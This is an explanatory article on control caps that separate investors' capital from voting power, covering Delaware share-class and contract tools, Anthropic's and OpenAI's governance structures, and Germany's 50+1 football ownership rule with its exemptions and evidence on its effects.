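# Ownership caps that keep outside investors from controlling mission-driven AI organizations

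## How votes, money and control come apart in a company

A control cap limits the votes or appointment rights an outside investor may hold in an organization, however much capital the investor supplies. Organizations adopt such caps when they need investors' money but serve a purpose that investors might not share. The best-known example is the 50+1 rule in the top two divisions of German football. A club may move its professional team into a company and sell shares in it, but the club, a non-profit association of members, must keep 50% of the votes plus one. The American AI developers OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have a similar problem on a far larger scale. They take billions of dollars from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google but do not want those companies to choose the people in charge. A nonprofit foundation therefore appoints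 OpenAI's directors, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's.

All of these arrangements depend on the same fact about companies: their owners can separate the right to profit from the right to decide.

### Share classes, partnerships and contracts

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profit and a vote at shareholders' meetings. The holder collects the profit as dividends or by selling the share for more than it cost. If every share has one vote, whoever buys most of the shares also gets control of the company. Petrucci (2025), in *The Contractual Limits of Control*, calls "one share, one vote" a bedrock principle from which some companies depart.

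Shareholders' votes matter mostly because they elect the board. Most large American companies incorporate in the state of Delaware, and the *Board of directors* (2024) section of the Delaware Code puts the board in charge of a company's business. Shareholders also vote directly on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter (the company's founding document), but not on budgets or products. To change a decision on those, a shareholder has to persuade the directors or replace them.

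Under section 212, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, each share carries one vote unless the company's charter sets a different rule. Section 151, in the *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, lets a company issue classes of shares with full, limited or no votes. Founders usually benefit from these arrangements. The legal scholars Shobe and Shobe define dual-class structures as those that give insiders voting rights that exceed their economic rights. In 2025, 41% of the companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

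Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, has five classes of shares. The single Class F share, held by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profit. Class N shares, which Amazon and Google hold, have the same claim on profit as the shares that the public can buy, but no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the two companies' stakes after the offering at 14.6% and 13.4%, so together they own 28% of the stock but elect no directors.

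The German engineering group Bosch separated voting rights from rights to profit even more sharply, and much earlier. By Bosch's own account, a charitable foundation holds 94% of its capital, while a separate trust company holds most of the votes. The foundation spends its dividends on good causes. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* records that the foundation transferred its votes to the trust company to keep philanthropy and business apart. When the Bosch family gave away nearly all of its remaining stake, it kept shares that make up 0.001% of the capital but carry around 7% of the votes, according to Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020).

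A charter can also make votes depend on who owns the share. This comes closest to a strict control cap, which applies to the holder. In 1977 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a railroad company's charter that reduced the voting power of large shareholders. Chief Justice Herrmann reasoned that the charter limited the rights of the stockholder, not the stock itself, because the same share would carry its full vote if a smaller shareholder owned it. Vice Chancellor Laster, a judge on Delaware's business court, later upheld the opposite arrangement at the dating company Bumble, where a share carries ten votes if it belongs to the founder or the investment firm Blackstone, and one vote otherwise.

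Limited partnerships, like share classes, can separate control from money. The general partner manages the business and is liable for its debts, while limited partners supply capital, share in the profit and ordinarily stay out of management. The general partner can be a small company with very little money, and whoever owns that company controls the whole business.

Contracts are the most flexible tool and the hardest for an outsider to see. *The Separation of Voting and Control* (Rauterberg, 2021) found that about 15% of companies that went public over a six-year period did so subject to a shareholder agreement, a contract among owners or between owners and the company. Most of these agreements gave particular shareholders the right to nominate directors. Before its stock-market listing in 2019, the ride-hailing company Uber filled all twelve board seats this way. Its main investors, founders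 and employees each had the right to name certain directors, and they promised to vote for one another's choices. Together they held a majority of the votes, so their choices were sure to be elected.

### One vote more than half

Suppose a sports association sets up a company to run its professional team, and the company's charter creates 1,000,000 votes. The association supplies 1% of the capital and gets 500,001 votes, while an investor supplies the other 99% and gets 499,999. *Tradition and Competition* (2025), a briefing on the German rule by the law firm Clifford Chance, gives these proportions for the football club RB Leipzig.

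If the company pays out €100 million in profit, the investor receives €99 million and the association €1 million. If someone buys the whole company, they split the price in the same way. But when the two sides vote on directors, the association's candidates win every seat, each by two votes.

New share issues also don't dilute a fixed fraction of this kind, which matters to a company that keeps raising money. A founder with 51% of ordinary shares drops to 42.5% if the company issues 20% more shares, all to others. Anthropic's Class F share stays at 50.1% however many shares the company issues.

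The charter can still weaken the association's position without changing its share of the votes. Delaware law lets a charter provide for cumulative voting, in which each holder multiplies its votes by the number of seats and may give them all to a few candidates. With nine seats, the association would then elect five directors and the investor four. With ten seats, each would elect five, so the association would no longer control the board despite holding a majority of the votes.

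Supermajority requirements have a larger effect. Section 216 lets a Delaware company set the number of votes required for any piece of business, and some decisions may need two-thirds or 85%. The calculations below assume that all 1,000,000 votes are cast.

| Majority required | Votes needed | Can the association pass it alone? | Smallest block that can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 500,001 | Yes | 500,000 |
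| Two-thirds | 666,667 | No, it is 166,666 short | 333,334 |
| 85% | 850,000 | No, it is 349,999 short | 150,001 |

When a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, neither side can pass it without the other. A blocking stake is a holding large enough to stop a decision but too small to pass one, and the higher the threshold, the smaller the holding needed to block. If three equal investors replaced the single investor, each would have about 16.7% of the votes. None of them could block a decision alone at a two-thirds threshold, but any one of them could at 85%.

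A high threshold helps the association when it wants a vote to fail. The association would want the highest possible threshold for abolishing the clause that gives it 500,001 votes, because the clause stays in place if the vote fails. But the same threshold gives the investor a veto over things the association wants to do, such as closing a profitable but harmful line of business. An investor who accepts a minority of the votes therefore has good reason to bargain over which decisions need more than a simple majority.

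Holders of non-voting shares can still block some charter amendments. Under the Delaware Code, an amendment that would harm the rights of one class of shares needs approval from a majority of that class, voting separately. This is one reason descriptions of non-voting stock usually include the words "except as otherwise required by law".

### Four sources of influence

An investor can influence a company through votes, board seats, consent rights and the company's dependence on that investor. These often come together, but an investor can have any one of them without the others.

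Shareholders use their votes to elect the board and settle the few questions put to them directly. Votes are public, countable and easy to cap.

A director can vote on board decisions, learn early what management plans and argue against those plans in meetings. An investor with 10% of the shares would normally lose every board election, but a nomination right like those at Uber gives it a director anyway. Although one director among twelve cannot decide much alone, directors who meet every few weeks rarely want to fight over each item, so a well-informed minority can get much of what it wants before a vote.

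Consent rights are contractual rights to block a specified decision without holding a majority of the votes. When the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it agreed to get its founder's approval in advance for more than 18 kinds of decision, including large debts, new shares, important contracts and the appointment of officers, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis Decision*. A Delaware court held much of the agreement invalid because it took too much power from the board. The state legislature then amended the law in 2024 to expressly allow companies to sign such contracts with stockholders. The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed the ruling because the challenge came too late, and it never decided whether the founder's rights had been lawful, as the law firm Akin Gump notes in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement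 Dispute*. The amendment largely settles that question for newer agreements, so a company can cap an investor's votes in its charter and still grant the same investor a long list of vetoes by contract.

A company can depend on an outside firm that has no legal right over its decisions. If one firm supplies most of a company's computers, or has promised the next round of money, the directors will consider that firm's reaction before deciding anything that matters to it. Several of Anthropic's suppliers also finance it. Broadcom sells it computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for some of that equipment, and bought about $1 billion of its stock in November 2026. Google bought $10 billion of stock at the same time and still has another $10 billion on offer, subject to conditions. AMD's promised money becomes available as its chips reach delivery and deployment milestones. These terms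 do not depend on how many votes the suppliers' shares carry. Zinner, who describes the terms, rightly cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

These firms are strategic investors, which means they have a business interest in the company, as supplier, customer or competitor, as well as a stake in its share price. A pension fund that buys the same stock is a financial investor and cares about the company's decisions only for their effect on that price. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before going public, describes the holders of Class N as "primarily strategic business partners". The description fits the buyers that Anthropic (2026) named when it sold $26 billion of these shares alongside the public offering: Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Google is both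 a supplier and a competitor, since it also develops the Gemini models.

Suppose an AI developer is considering delaying a new model by six months. A financial investor will consider how the delay affects the value of its shares. A cloud company that owns shares and also charges the developer by use stands to lose six months of that model's bills as well. A rival that owns shares might welcome the delay, because it may gain more from it than its shares lose. The size of a strategic investor's stake is therefore a poor guide to what the investor wants, and the investor's interests can conflict with those of every other shareholder.

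### Safety authority

Safety authority here means the power to delay, restrict or stop the training or release of an AI model on safety grounds, and to appoint or remove those who hold that power. A developer might want to keep it from investors because shareholders bear the cost of a halt, while much of the harm a halt might prevent would fall on people who own no shares. Investors would therefore have a motive to use the authority too seldom. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure in Anthropic's October filing, and Zinner puts the company's commitments of all kinds at roughly $900 billion, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. With bills this large, a halt costs money from the first day. But a real catastrophe would ruin the investors too, and whoever holds the authority in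 their place may be no more careful. Outside investors cannot outvote Anthropic's founders, yet the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Competition with other developers also discourages halts, and a control cap does not remove that pressure.

American law lets mission-driven companies organize as public benefit corporations. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Public benefit corporation status gives directors legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit. Under the Delaware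 Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a director's decision meets the balancing duty if it is informed, disinterested, and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve.

The same latitude protects directors who put profit first. They owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. The statute sets this threshold in shares and doesn't mention votes, so as worded it could let Amazon sue with stock that elects no directors. The form therefore leaves the outcome to whoever has the votes to choose the board.

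A German-style control cap limits an investor's votes. In a football club or an AI developer, it might also limit what the investor can do through board seats, consent rights and the organization's dependence on the investor, if a majority of the votes makes the association or trust strong enough to refuse those other forms of influence. But an investor that cannot buy votes can still bargain with its money, and it may ask for a veto or a supply contract in return.

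## The 50+1 rule: what it says, why it was adopted and what it has done

Until 1998, every team in Germany's top two football divisions belonged to a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*, or e.V.). These associations have members but no owners, so they have no shares to sell. A club that wanted more money than it earned from tickets, broadcasting and sponsorship had to borrow it or find a donor.

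On 24 October 1998 the assembly of the German Football Association (DFB) allowed clubs to move their professional teams into companies. The reform was meant to open new sources of finance and make it easier to include other interest groups in the organization, according to the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Kartellrechtliche Aspekte der 50+1-Regel der Deutschen Fußball Liga*, 2022). Germany was the last of Europe's five big football countries to do so, as Rojahn notes in a master's thesis, *The Impact of Majority Investors on the Financial and Sporting Performance* (2025).

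The DFB attached the 50+1 rule to the permission because it distrusted the investors it was letting in. In its key-points paper of March 1999, it warned that football companies could become the plaything of investors. Becher and Burbach (2018) also describe a fear that matches between teams would turn into contests between industrial groups. Insolvency was another concern, because a bankrupt investor's creditors could seize its shares in the club and an administrator could sell them to anyone.

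The DFB also wanted to keep professional and amateur football together, partly so that clubs kept their influence over young players, and it wanted spin-offs to disturb competition between the clubs as little as possible. Most of the later dispute over the evidence arises because a rule can achieve one of these aims and fail at the other.

### What section 8 requires

The rule is now in section 8 of the statutes of the league association, whose members are the 36 clubs in the top two divisions. The DFB's statutes contain a matching clause.

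Under section 8, a company can obtain a licence to play only if a parent club holds at least 50% of the votes plus one at the shareholders' meeting. The parent club must have its own football department, and the team must have qualified through its results when the company first applies. An investor therefore cannot set up a company, hire players and buy a place in the league. The parent club and the company cannot both hold a licence.

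RB Leipzig's parent club passes this vote test with its 1% of the capital. But a majority of the votes would not keep an investor from gaining control if the investor could take over the parent club. Section 8 therefore requires the parent club to be legally independent, so no other entity may have a legally controlling or co-controlling influence over it. "Co-controlling" presumably covers an outsider who cannot give the club orders but whose agreement it needs for its main decisions. The word "legally" narrows the test, because a sponsor that pays most of a club's bills may have great influence over it without any legal right to decide anything.

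The independence test also applies only to the parent club. For the spun-off company, the test in section 8 is who has the majority of the votes, and the clause does not limit the consent rights the company may grant an investor by contract.

Another paragraph bars a licensed club or company from owning a stake, directly or indirectly, in another company in the two divisions. Without this ban, a club could buy into a rival and then play against it. The ban also covers members of the governing bodies of these clubs and companies, and a stake held by the parent club counts as an indirect stake of its company.

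Section 8 also stops investors from gaining control through a club's commercial contracts. Without this rule, a club could keep its votes but hand its sponsorship and broadcasting contracts to a marketing company that an investor owns. If such a company signs contracts in its own name or the club's, the club must hold a majority in it, unless the club reserves the right to approve each of these contracts in advance.

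The league association's executive committee can exempt a benefactor that has supported a club substantially for more than 20 years.

### The partnership variant

Many clubs have chosen to become a partnership limited by shares (*Kommanditgesellschaft auf Aktien*, or KGaA), a form of limited partnership whose investors hold shares. In a KGaA, the parent club can hold fewer than half of the votes and still comply with the 50+1 rule.

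In an ordinary German stock corporation (AG), shareholders elect a supervisory board, which appoints the managers. Whoever holds a majority of the votes can therefore replace the managers by first replacing the board. In a KGaA, the general partner manages the company by right. The shareholders still elect a supervisory board, but it does not choose the managers, and the shareholders cannot amend the charter without the general partner's consent.

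Section 8 adapts the vote test to this structure. The general partner must be the parent club or a subsidiary it fully controls. The parent club may then hold less than 50% of the votes at the shareholders' meeting, provided that its position is comparable to that of a majority shareholder. In particular, the general partner must have its full legal power to manage and represent the company. The vote test for other companies has no comparable condition, so the statutes are stricter with partnerships on this point.

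Borussia Dortmund is the best-known case. The company that runs its team is a publicly traded KGaA, and the parent club owns only a small part of its shares. The general partner is a separate limited company, Borussia Dortmund Geschäftsführungs-GmbH, which the parent club controls 100% (Bien and Becker 2026, *50+1-Regel ohne Ausnahmen*). A buyer of every share on the market would be entitled to nearly all of the company's profit but could not dismiss its managing directors.

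The intermediate company also protects the parent club from the partnership's debts. The general partner is a limited company, so the club risks only what it has put in.

### What investors can still buy

The rule lets investors buy large stakes. The carmaker Audi, the sportswear maker Adidas and the insurer Allianz each own 8.33% of FC Bayern München AG, the company that runs Bayern Munich's team. The parent club owns the remaining 75% or so, well above what the 50+1 rule requires. This lets the club change the company's charter alone, because German law requires three-quarters of the capital represented at a meeting to change a stock corporation's charter. A parent club with a bare majority would need an investor's agreement.

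FC Augsburg is at the other extreme, with an investor company holding more than 99% of the capital in its KGaA. According to Rojahn, Klaus Hofmann was simultaneously president of the parent club, managing director on the football side and chief executive of the investor company until May 2022. The structure complied with the rule, even though the person whose job was to represent the members against the investors also represented the investors. Section 8's test of legal independence does not cover such an overlap.

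Augsburg is unusual. Rojahn sorted 33 clubs by their ownership in the 2022/23 season:

| Who owned the capital | Clubs |
|---|---|
| The parent club alone, with or without a spin-off | 19 |
| The parent club, with outside investors below 50% | 7 |
| An outside investor above 50%, without a majority of the votes | 5 |
| An investor with a formal exemption from the rule | 2 |

More than half of these clubs had no outside shareholder. The 50+1 rule allowed them to sell almost all of their capital, so either they did not want investors or they could not find any who would buy shares on these terms.

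An investor without control is still entitled to a share of the profits. Investors in Hannover 96 had agreed to leave profits in the company for the club's purposes. One of them, who held 11.4%, later sued to have his share paid out, and the club lost the case in 2018. Becher and Burbach take this as a warning that clubs should not expect altruism from shareholders, however the votes are distributed.

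### A licence as the sanction

The league association enforces the rule through licensing, which every team in the top two divisions must go through each year. *Fiskalregeln im Profifußball* (Budzinski and Haucap, 2026) describes regulations of more than 400 pages, covering liquidity, stadiums, youth academies, employment contracts and participation in a video-game league. Compliance with the 50+1 rule is one of the legal criteria, and a company without a compliant structure gets no licence and cannot compete.

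This makes the sanction very strong. An investor who bought a majority of the votes might own them validly under company law, but would then control a team with no opponents. Budzinski and Haucap point out that most firms can produce their goods without competitors, while a football team needs at least one opponent to produce a match. The league association also has no rival in Germany. *Zwischen Wettbewerbsorganisation und Wettbewerbsverzerrungen* (Budzinski, Feddersen and Kunz-Kaltenhäuser, 2023) mentions that professional boxing has several competing federations. A boxer who dislikes the terms of one can try another. If German football had a second top division with weaker rules, investors could take their teams there.

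But excluding a popular club also hurts the competition that excludes it. In February 2020 UEFA, the European football federation, banned Manchester City from its competitions for two years and fined the club €30 million over its reporting of sponsorship income. The Court of Arbitration for Sport lifted the ban that July and cut the fine to €10 million. Budzinski and Haucap doubt that a threat to exclude a club as prominent as Real Madrid is fully credible, and the same doubt would apply to a threat to refuse Bayern Munich a licence. The German rule is probably easier to enforce than UEFA's, though, because the league association can read a club's charter before the season starts, when the club can still correct it. UEFA has to work out afterwards whether a sponsor paid a fair price.

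### Money for the clubs

The rule makes shares in German clubs less attractive because investors cannot buy control. Becher and Burbach argue that this hinders clubs that want wealthy investors and puts them at a disadvantage against clubs elsewhere in the EU. Bien and Becker go further and call the rule a considerable restriction on access to finance, an essential resource in football. Their article grew out of a legal opinion for a party to the antitrust proceedings, so it is partly advocacy. The Federal Cartel Office, Germany's competition authority, declared the rule compatible with antitrust law in August 2026, as Cunningham (2026) reports in *Germany’s competition authority backs Bundesliga’s 50+1 rule*.

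The 50+1 rule almost certainly reduces investment in clubs, but nobody knows by how much, because we can't observe the investments that did not happen. It does not deter every investor, since some clubs have sold most of their capital without giving up voting control.

It is also unclear whether such money helps. Rojahn compared clubs whose investors held most of the capital with other clubs in the top two divisions from 2017/18 to 2022/23. The clubs with majority investors were less profitable, did worse on the pitch and had no significant advantage in revenue. This result deserves little weight because only five clubs were in the investor group, the period includes the pandemic, and a club already in trouble may be more willing to sell. Augsburg does not fit that last explanation, since it finished eighth and then fifth in the two seasons before its investor took over most of the capital.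 Earlier studies that Rojahn reviews also cover other leagues and link investors to higher revenue and better results but lower profits.

### Competitive balance

In the most ambitious test of the rule, *Decreasing financial imbalances or distorting competition*, Budzinski and Kunz-Kaltenhäuser (2025) examined whether it has made the Bundesliga, the top division, more equal. They collected data on 47 teams over 30 seasons, from 1989/90 to 2018/19, and compared the budgets and sporting success of clubs that the rule restricts with those of exempt clubs.

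Their method, difference-in-differences, compares changes over time in two groups. In an invented example, the average budget of the exempted clubs rises by €60 million, from €40 million to €100 million, while that of the restricted clubs rises by €30 million, from €30 million to €60 million. The method attributes the extra €30 million to the exemption, on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount. Budzinski and Kunz-Kaltenhäuser found no evidence that the rule equalizes the league, but they did find anticompetitive effects and distortions.

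The three exempted clubs, Bayer Leverkusen, VfL Wolfsburg and TSG Hoffenheim, are a weak basis for such a comparison. Only Leverkusen played in the Bundesliga throughout the 1990s. Wolfsburg reached it in 1997 and Hoffenheim in 2008, so top-division data contain very little about the exempted clubs from before the rule. The DFB also introduced the rule at the same time as it allowed clubs to spin off their teams, so a comparison of the years before and after 1998 reflects both changes.

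More data also would not show how the league would look if no club were bound by the rule, because the comparison can only show what a club gains from an exemption while its rivals remain bound. Without the rule, all of the clubs could bid for investors and for the same players. Evidence that the exemptions distort competition is therefore a much weaker argument against the rule itself than against the exemptions.

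Budzinski and colleagues also found that, on two standard measures, the clubs' budgets started to become more unequal at about the time the rule came in. The first measure, the Gini coefficient, is 0 if all budgets are equal and approaches 1 as a single club takes everything. The second, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of each club's share of total spending. It is about 0.056 for 18 equal clubs and about 0.078 if one club has 20% and the other 17 split the rest equally.

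They suggest this could be because investors often choose clubs outside the richest group, so a rule that discourages investment can preserve the lead of clubs that were already rich. Investors are likely to make clubs less equal when the clubs start with similar budgets, but German clubs already differed widely in 1998. Bayern Munich won every championship from 2013 to 2023, and Leverkusen, which has an exemption from the rule, ended the run.

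Still, the timing alone doesn't show that the rule caused the widening gap. Broadcasting income grew over the same decades, and so did the money from playing in UEFA's Champions League, which goes to clubs that are already successful. *The Impact of the Champions League on the Competitiveness of Clubs* describes how participants can invest this money in their squads, and weaker clubs complain that this makes the league less balanced. A club that qualifies often enough can pull away from the others without any outside investor. The evidence does support the more modest conclusion that the 50+1 rule has not kept the league balanced.

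### Results in Europe and insolvencies

Critics of the rule often say that German clubs are falling behind in European competitions. English clubs, many of them under foreign owners, can pay higher wages and so attract better players. But the Premier League also earns far more from broadcasting than the Bundesliga, so comparing the two countries cannot separate the effect of ownership from that of television money. German clubs have also won major titles under the rule. Bayern won the Champions League in 2001, 2013 and 2020, and Eintracht Frankfurt won the Europa League, UEFA's second competition, in 2022. A few finals are poor evidence either way, though, because each is a single match.

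Supporters of the rule point to the clubs' finances. Rojahn cites a 2017 study in which Acero and colleagues found German clubs more profitable than those in the other four big leagues and attributed this to the German system of governance. But the licensing procedure could also explain the difference, because German clubs have to pass its financial checks. The DFB has required licences since the Bundesliga's first season in 1963/64, 35 years before the 50+1 rule. The checks exist largely to prevent a club from going bankrupt mid-season, which would deprive its remaining opponents of matches and income. Budzinski and Haucap think that even mild financial rules are enough to prevent this.

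Every club in the two divisions faces the licensing checks, and nearly all also face the 50+1 rule, so it would be hard to tell from a low number of insolvencies which of the two was responsible. From the 2026/27 season, the league association also limits what clubs may spend on their squads, which adds a third influence to separate.

Control by members does not guarantee good management. 1. FC Kaiserslautern, whose professional team had always been part of the members' association, fell to the third division in 2018 after years of mismanagement. That June its members voted to spin the team off, with about 92% in favour. Becher and Burbach use the club to argue that a parent club does not necessarily understand its finances better than an investor would. The example does not remove the original worry that an investor might go bankrupt, but the rule addresses that worry only partly. An administrator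 can still sell a bankrupt investor's shares to a buyer the club does not know. The rule prevents that buyer from gaining a majority of the votes, but the club may still have lost the money it was counting on.

### What members get

The strongest argument for the rule is that it directly protects members' control. Budzinski and colleagues reject the argument from competitive balance, but accept that the rule secures the influence of clubs and their members over the professional teams, and that this can be valuable in itself. They leave open how much amateur sport gains from its connection to those teams. The league association claims wider benefits, including high attendances, low ticket prices and a strong fan culture, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *German football’s unique 50+1 ownership rule assessed as “unproblematic”* (2021). Members who attend matches would plausibly vote against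 expensive tickets. But large stadiums and local habits also contribute to high attendances, and there is no German league without the rule for comparison.

The sports scientist Sebastian Bauers studied the rule through the people it affects. In presenting his doctoral research, Leipzig University (2020) said that abolishing the rule would curtail participation. In related work, *Regulation von beherrschendem Einfluss im deutschen Profifußball* (Bauers, Lammert and Hovemann, 2013) surveys clubs in the top four tiers, and *Stakeholderorientierte Perspektiven in der sportpolitischen Diskussion von beherrschendem Einfluss im deutschen Profifußball* (Bauers and Hovemann, 2019) surveys investors. Surveys are a good way to learn what clubs and investors want from the rule, but they cannot measure how much of the members' present influence would survive without it, since some clubs might choose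 to keep a majority of the votes.

Fans' influence also varies widely under the same rule. HHL (2025), a business school in Leipzig, divides German professional clubs into those where fans largely determine decisions, such as FC St. Pauli and Union Berlin, those centred on fans, and those independent of them. The last group includes Wolfsburg, which is exempt from the rule, and RB Leipzig, which is bound by it. Section 8 guarantees the parent club a majority of the votes in the company, but it does not require the club to admit ordinary fans as voting members.

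## Leverkusen, Wolfsburg and Hoffenheim: clubs exempted from the rule

Outside investors have held a majority of the votes at three German clubs with the league association's permission. Bayer, the pharmaceutical and agricultural company, controls Bayer 04 Leverkusen. The carmaker Volkswagen controls VfL Wolfsburg, and Dietmar Hopp, a co-founder of the software company SAP, controlled TSG Hoffenheim until 2023. All three investors used the benefactor exemption, which began as a concession to two companies and later opened to others.

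### The terms of the exemption

A benefactor must have supported football at the parent club for more than 20 years, without interruption and to a substantial degree. The league association's executive committee decides on each application. As worded, the ban on interruptions would make a sponsor restart the 20 years if it stopped paying for one season in its nineteenth year.

A successful applicant must keep funding the club's amateur football at the same level as before. A benefactor whose past spending went mostly to the professional team therefore takes on a fairly light obligation.

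The benefactor also cannot sell its shares in the spun-off company. It may only return them to the parent club free of charge, and the company loses its licence if the benefactor breaks this condition, according to the statutes quoted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. A company that supported a club with €5 million a year would have spent €100 million before it could apply, and the majority it then received would have no resale value. These terms should put off anyone who hopes to buy a club cheaply and sell it at a profit, but they are less of an obstacle to a company that wants publicity. Bien and Becker point out that buyers of clubs usually want more than a financial return, and that a club's advertising value is greater for an owner who controls it.

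The statutes do not specify how much support is "substantial". The league association addressed the requirements at a members' meeting on 4 December 2014 and sent the clubs guidelines eight days later. Bien and Becker cite these guidelines as making the exemption more precise. How support is measured matters because football budgets have grown so much. A sum that paid for most of a small club's team in 1990 might not have covered one good player's wages in 2014. Measuring support against the club's budget, or against what its main sponsor pays, would correct for this. But it would also disadvantage a benefactor whose club did well, because the same payment would count for less as the club's other income grew.

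### The arbitration of 2011

Bayer Leverkusen asked for the exemption, according to Becher and Burbach, and critics nicknamed it the "lex Leverkusen". Its supporters argued that long-standing sponsors had committed themselves to their clubs before the 50+1 rule existed, so the rule should not take away what they had built up.

The original exemption had a cut-off date of 1 January 1999, but accounts differ on how it applied. Becher and Burbach write that a sponsor's support had to have begun before that date. *Die „50+1“-Regelung nach dem Schiedsspruch*, by the lawyer Ouart (2011), says the support had to have lasted 20 years by then, so only sponsors who had started before 1979 could qualify. Ouart's version fits the later history better. Hopp began supporting Hoffenheim around 1990 and would have met the looser test by about 2010, but he obtained his exemption only after the cut-off was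 removed.

Hannover 96, whose president Martin Kind wanted control of the professional team, challenged the 50+1 rule before the professional leagues' permanent arbitration tribunal. In late August 2011 the tribunal left the rule in place but declared the cut-off date void. According to Ouart, there were serious doubts that the existing version of the rule complied with European competition law and the principle of equal treatment.

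Ouart's version of the cut-off raises a problem of equal treatment. Suppose one company began supporting its club in 1975 and another in 1985. By 2006 the second company has supported its club for 21 years, which is more than the minimum, but under this version it can never qualify. It has a fair complaint even if the exemption is only meant to protect reliance, since it also made its commitment before 1998.

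A sponsor that arrived in 2000 has no such complaint, because it knew about the rule and could not reasonably have expected to gain control. A clause that protects existing expectations needs a cut-off date, though perhaps a later one than the league had chosen. By removing the date altogether, the tribunal treated sponsors more equally but changed the purpose of the exemption. Investors who arrived after the rule took effect could now earn control by supporting a club for 20 years.

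Abolishing the exemption would also have made the terms equal, but it would have given Hannover 96 nothing. Ouart, who had long argued that a ban on majority investors could not last, welcomed the ruling as a compromise but criticized the 20-year wait. Professional clubs rarely plan even a few years ahead, so Ouart expected the wait to keep preventing majority investments. Ouart also thought the European Court of Justice would probably have struck down the old rule if anyone had challenged it there. Nobody had tested that prediction in a German state court by November 2022, when the parliament's research service reviewed the case law.

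Kind himself gained little from the ruling. DW's *Martin Kind to assume full control of Hannover 96* (2017) predicted that he would become the fourth exception, but the executive committee refused his application in July 2018.

### Bayer, Volkswagen and Hopp

Bayer's case was the easiest. Its employees initiated the founding of the Leverkusen club in 1904, more than 90 years before the 50+1 rule took effect. Bayer owns all of the company that runs the professional team, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Has the 50+1 Rule in German Football Reached Its Expiration Date* (2021). The parent club therefore has no votes in that company.

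Volkswagen's history at Wolfsburg is more than 40 years shorter, and sources disagree about when it began. Bien and Becker write that the club has represented Volkswagen's company sport since 1945. The parliament's research service says that Wolfsburg was not a works sports club and that Volkswagen has been its main sponsor since 1952. Even if Volkswagen's support began only in 1952, it had lasted more than 45 years by 1999, so the company passed either version of the original test.

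Hopp's exemption went further than the earlier ones. The league approved it in December 2014, the same month as the new guidelines, and it took effect on 1 July 2015. The German weekly Jungle World noted at the time that the league had previously exempted only companies, and had always justified this by the clubs' special history as works teams. Hopp was a private individual and Hoffenheim had no such history, so his case rested on how much money he had put into the club and for how many years.

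Hoffenheim reached the Bundesliga in 2008, seven years before the exemption took effect, so Hopp had funded much of the club's rise while the parent club still held the majority of the votes. The exemption turned his influence, which had come from the club's dependence on him, into a legal right that he could have used even if he had stopped funding the professional team.

Hopp returned the majority of the votes to the parent club in 2023. Opposing fans had abused him for years as a symbol of bought success, and the Federal Cartel Office's review had put the future of all the exemptions in doubt. Both pressures probably contributed to his decision. He gave up less influence than it might seem. A benefactor who returns voting control to the members can still own most of the capital, and he keeps influence over the club as long as it depends on his money.

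### Are the exemptions fair?

The 50+1 rule was meant to keep out investors who, the German Football Association feared, would treat clubs as playthings. The argument for the exemptions is that a company that has stayed for a century and cannot sell its shares is a very different kind of owner. Taking away Bayer's control would also upset an arrangement that the league has accepted since the rule began. Bayer has presumably paid for players, staff and buildings expecting to keep deciding how the club used them.

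Bayer (2026) adds that it is the largest employer in Leverkusen and one of Germany's biggest supporters of sport, from elite teams to youth and disability sport. Volkswagen can make a similar argument in Wolfsburg. These facts show strong local ties, but the jobs at Bayer's headquarters do not depend on who appoints the football club's managers. The sports funding is more relevant, since a company that lost control of its team might spend less.

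Bien and Becker defend the exemption as a safety valve. Without it, they argue, only a registered association could ever control a club in the top two divisions, whether by buying one, founding one or taking a smaller club up through the leagues. The rule would then restrict competition more severely and be harder to defend in court. Their argument is reasonable, but the exemption is very narrow. Only three investors have qualified since 1998, and Ouart's complaint about the 20-year wait applies to any future applicant.

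Rivals object that the exempted clubs compete on different terms. If Leverkusen needs money, its owner can provide it and decide how the club spends it. A club such as 1. FC Köln can sell an investor shares but not control, and will probably get less money for them. Budzinski and Kunz-Kaltenhäuser's evidence of distorted competition is about this difference.

Another problem is that Volkswagen controls Wolfsburg while also having a financial interest in two of Wolfsburg's opponents. Its subsidiary Audi is a shareholder in Bayern Munich, and another subsidiary, the sports-car maker Porsche, has a stake in VfB Stuttgart. These holdings do not carry control, and the 50+1 rule prevents Volkswagen from gaining it at either club.

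The 20-year requirement also favours wealth as much as loyalty. Ordinary members may have supported a club for longer than any company has, but they get only one vote each in the parent club. The exemption gives a single benefactor more power than all of them together because it has paid more. It rewards long-term funding, which is easier for a large company that gets advertising in return.

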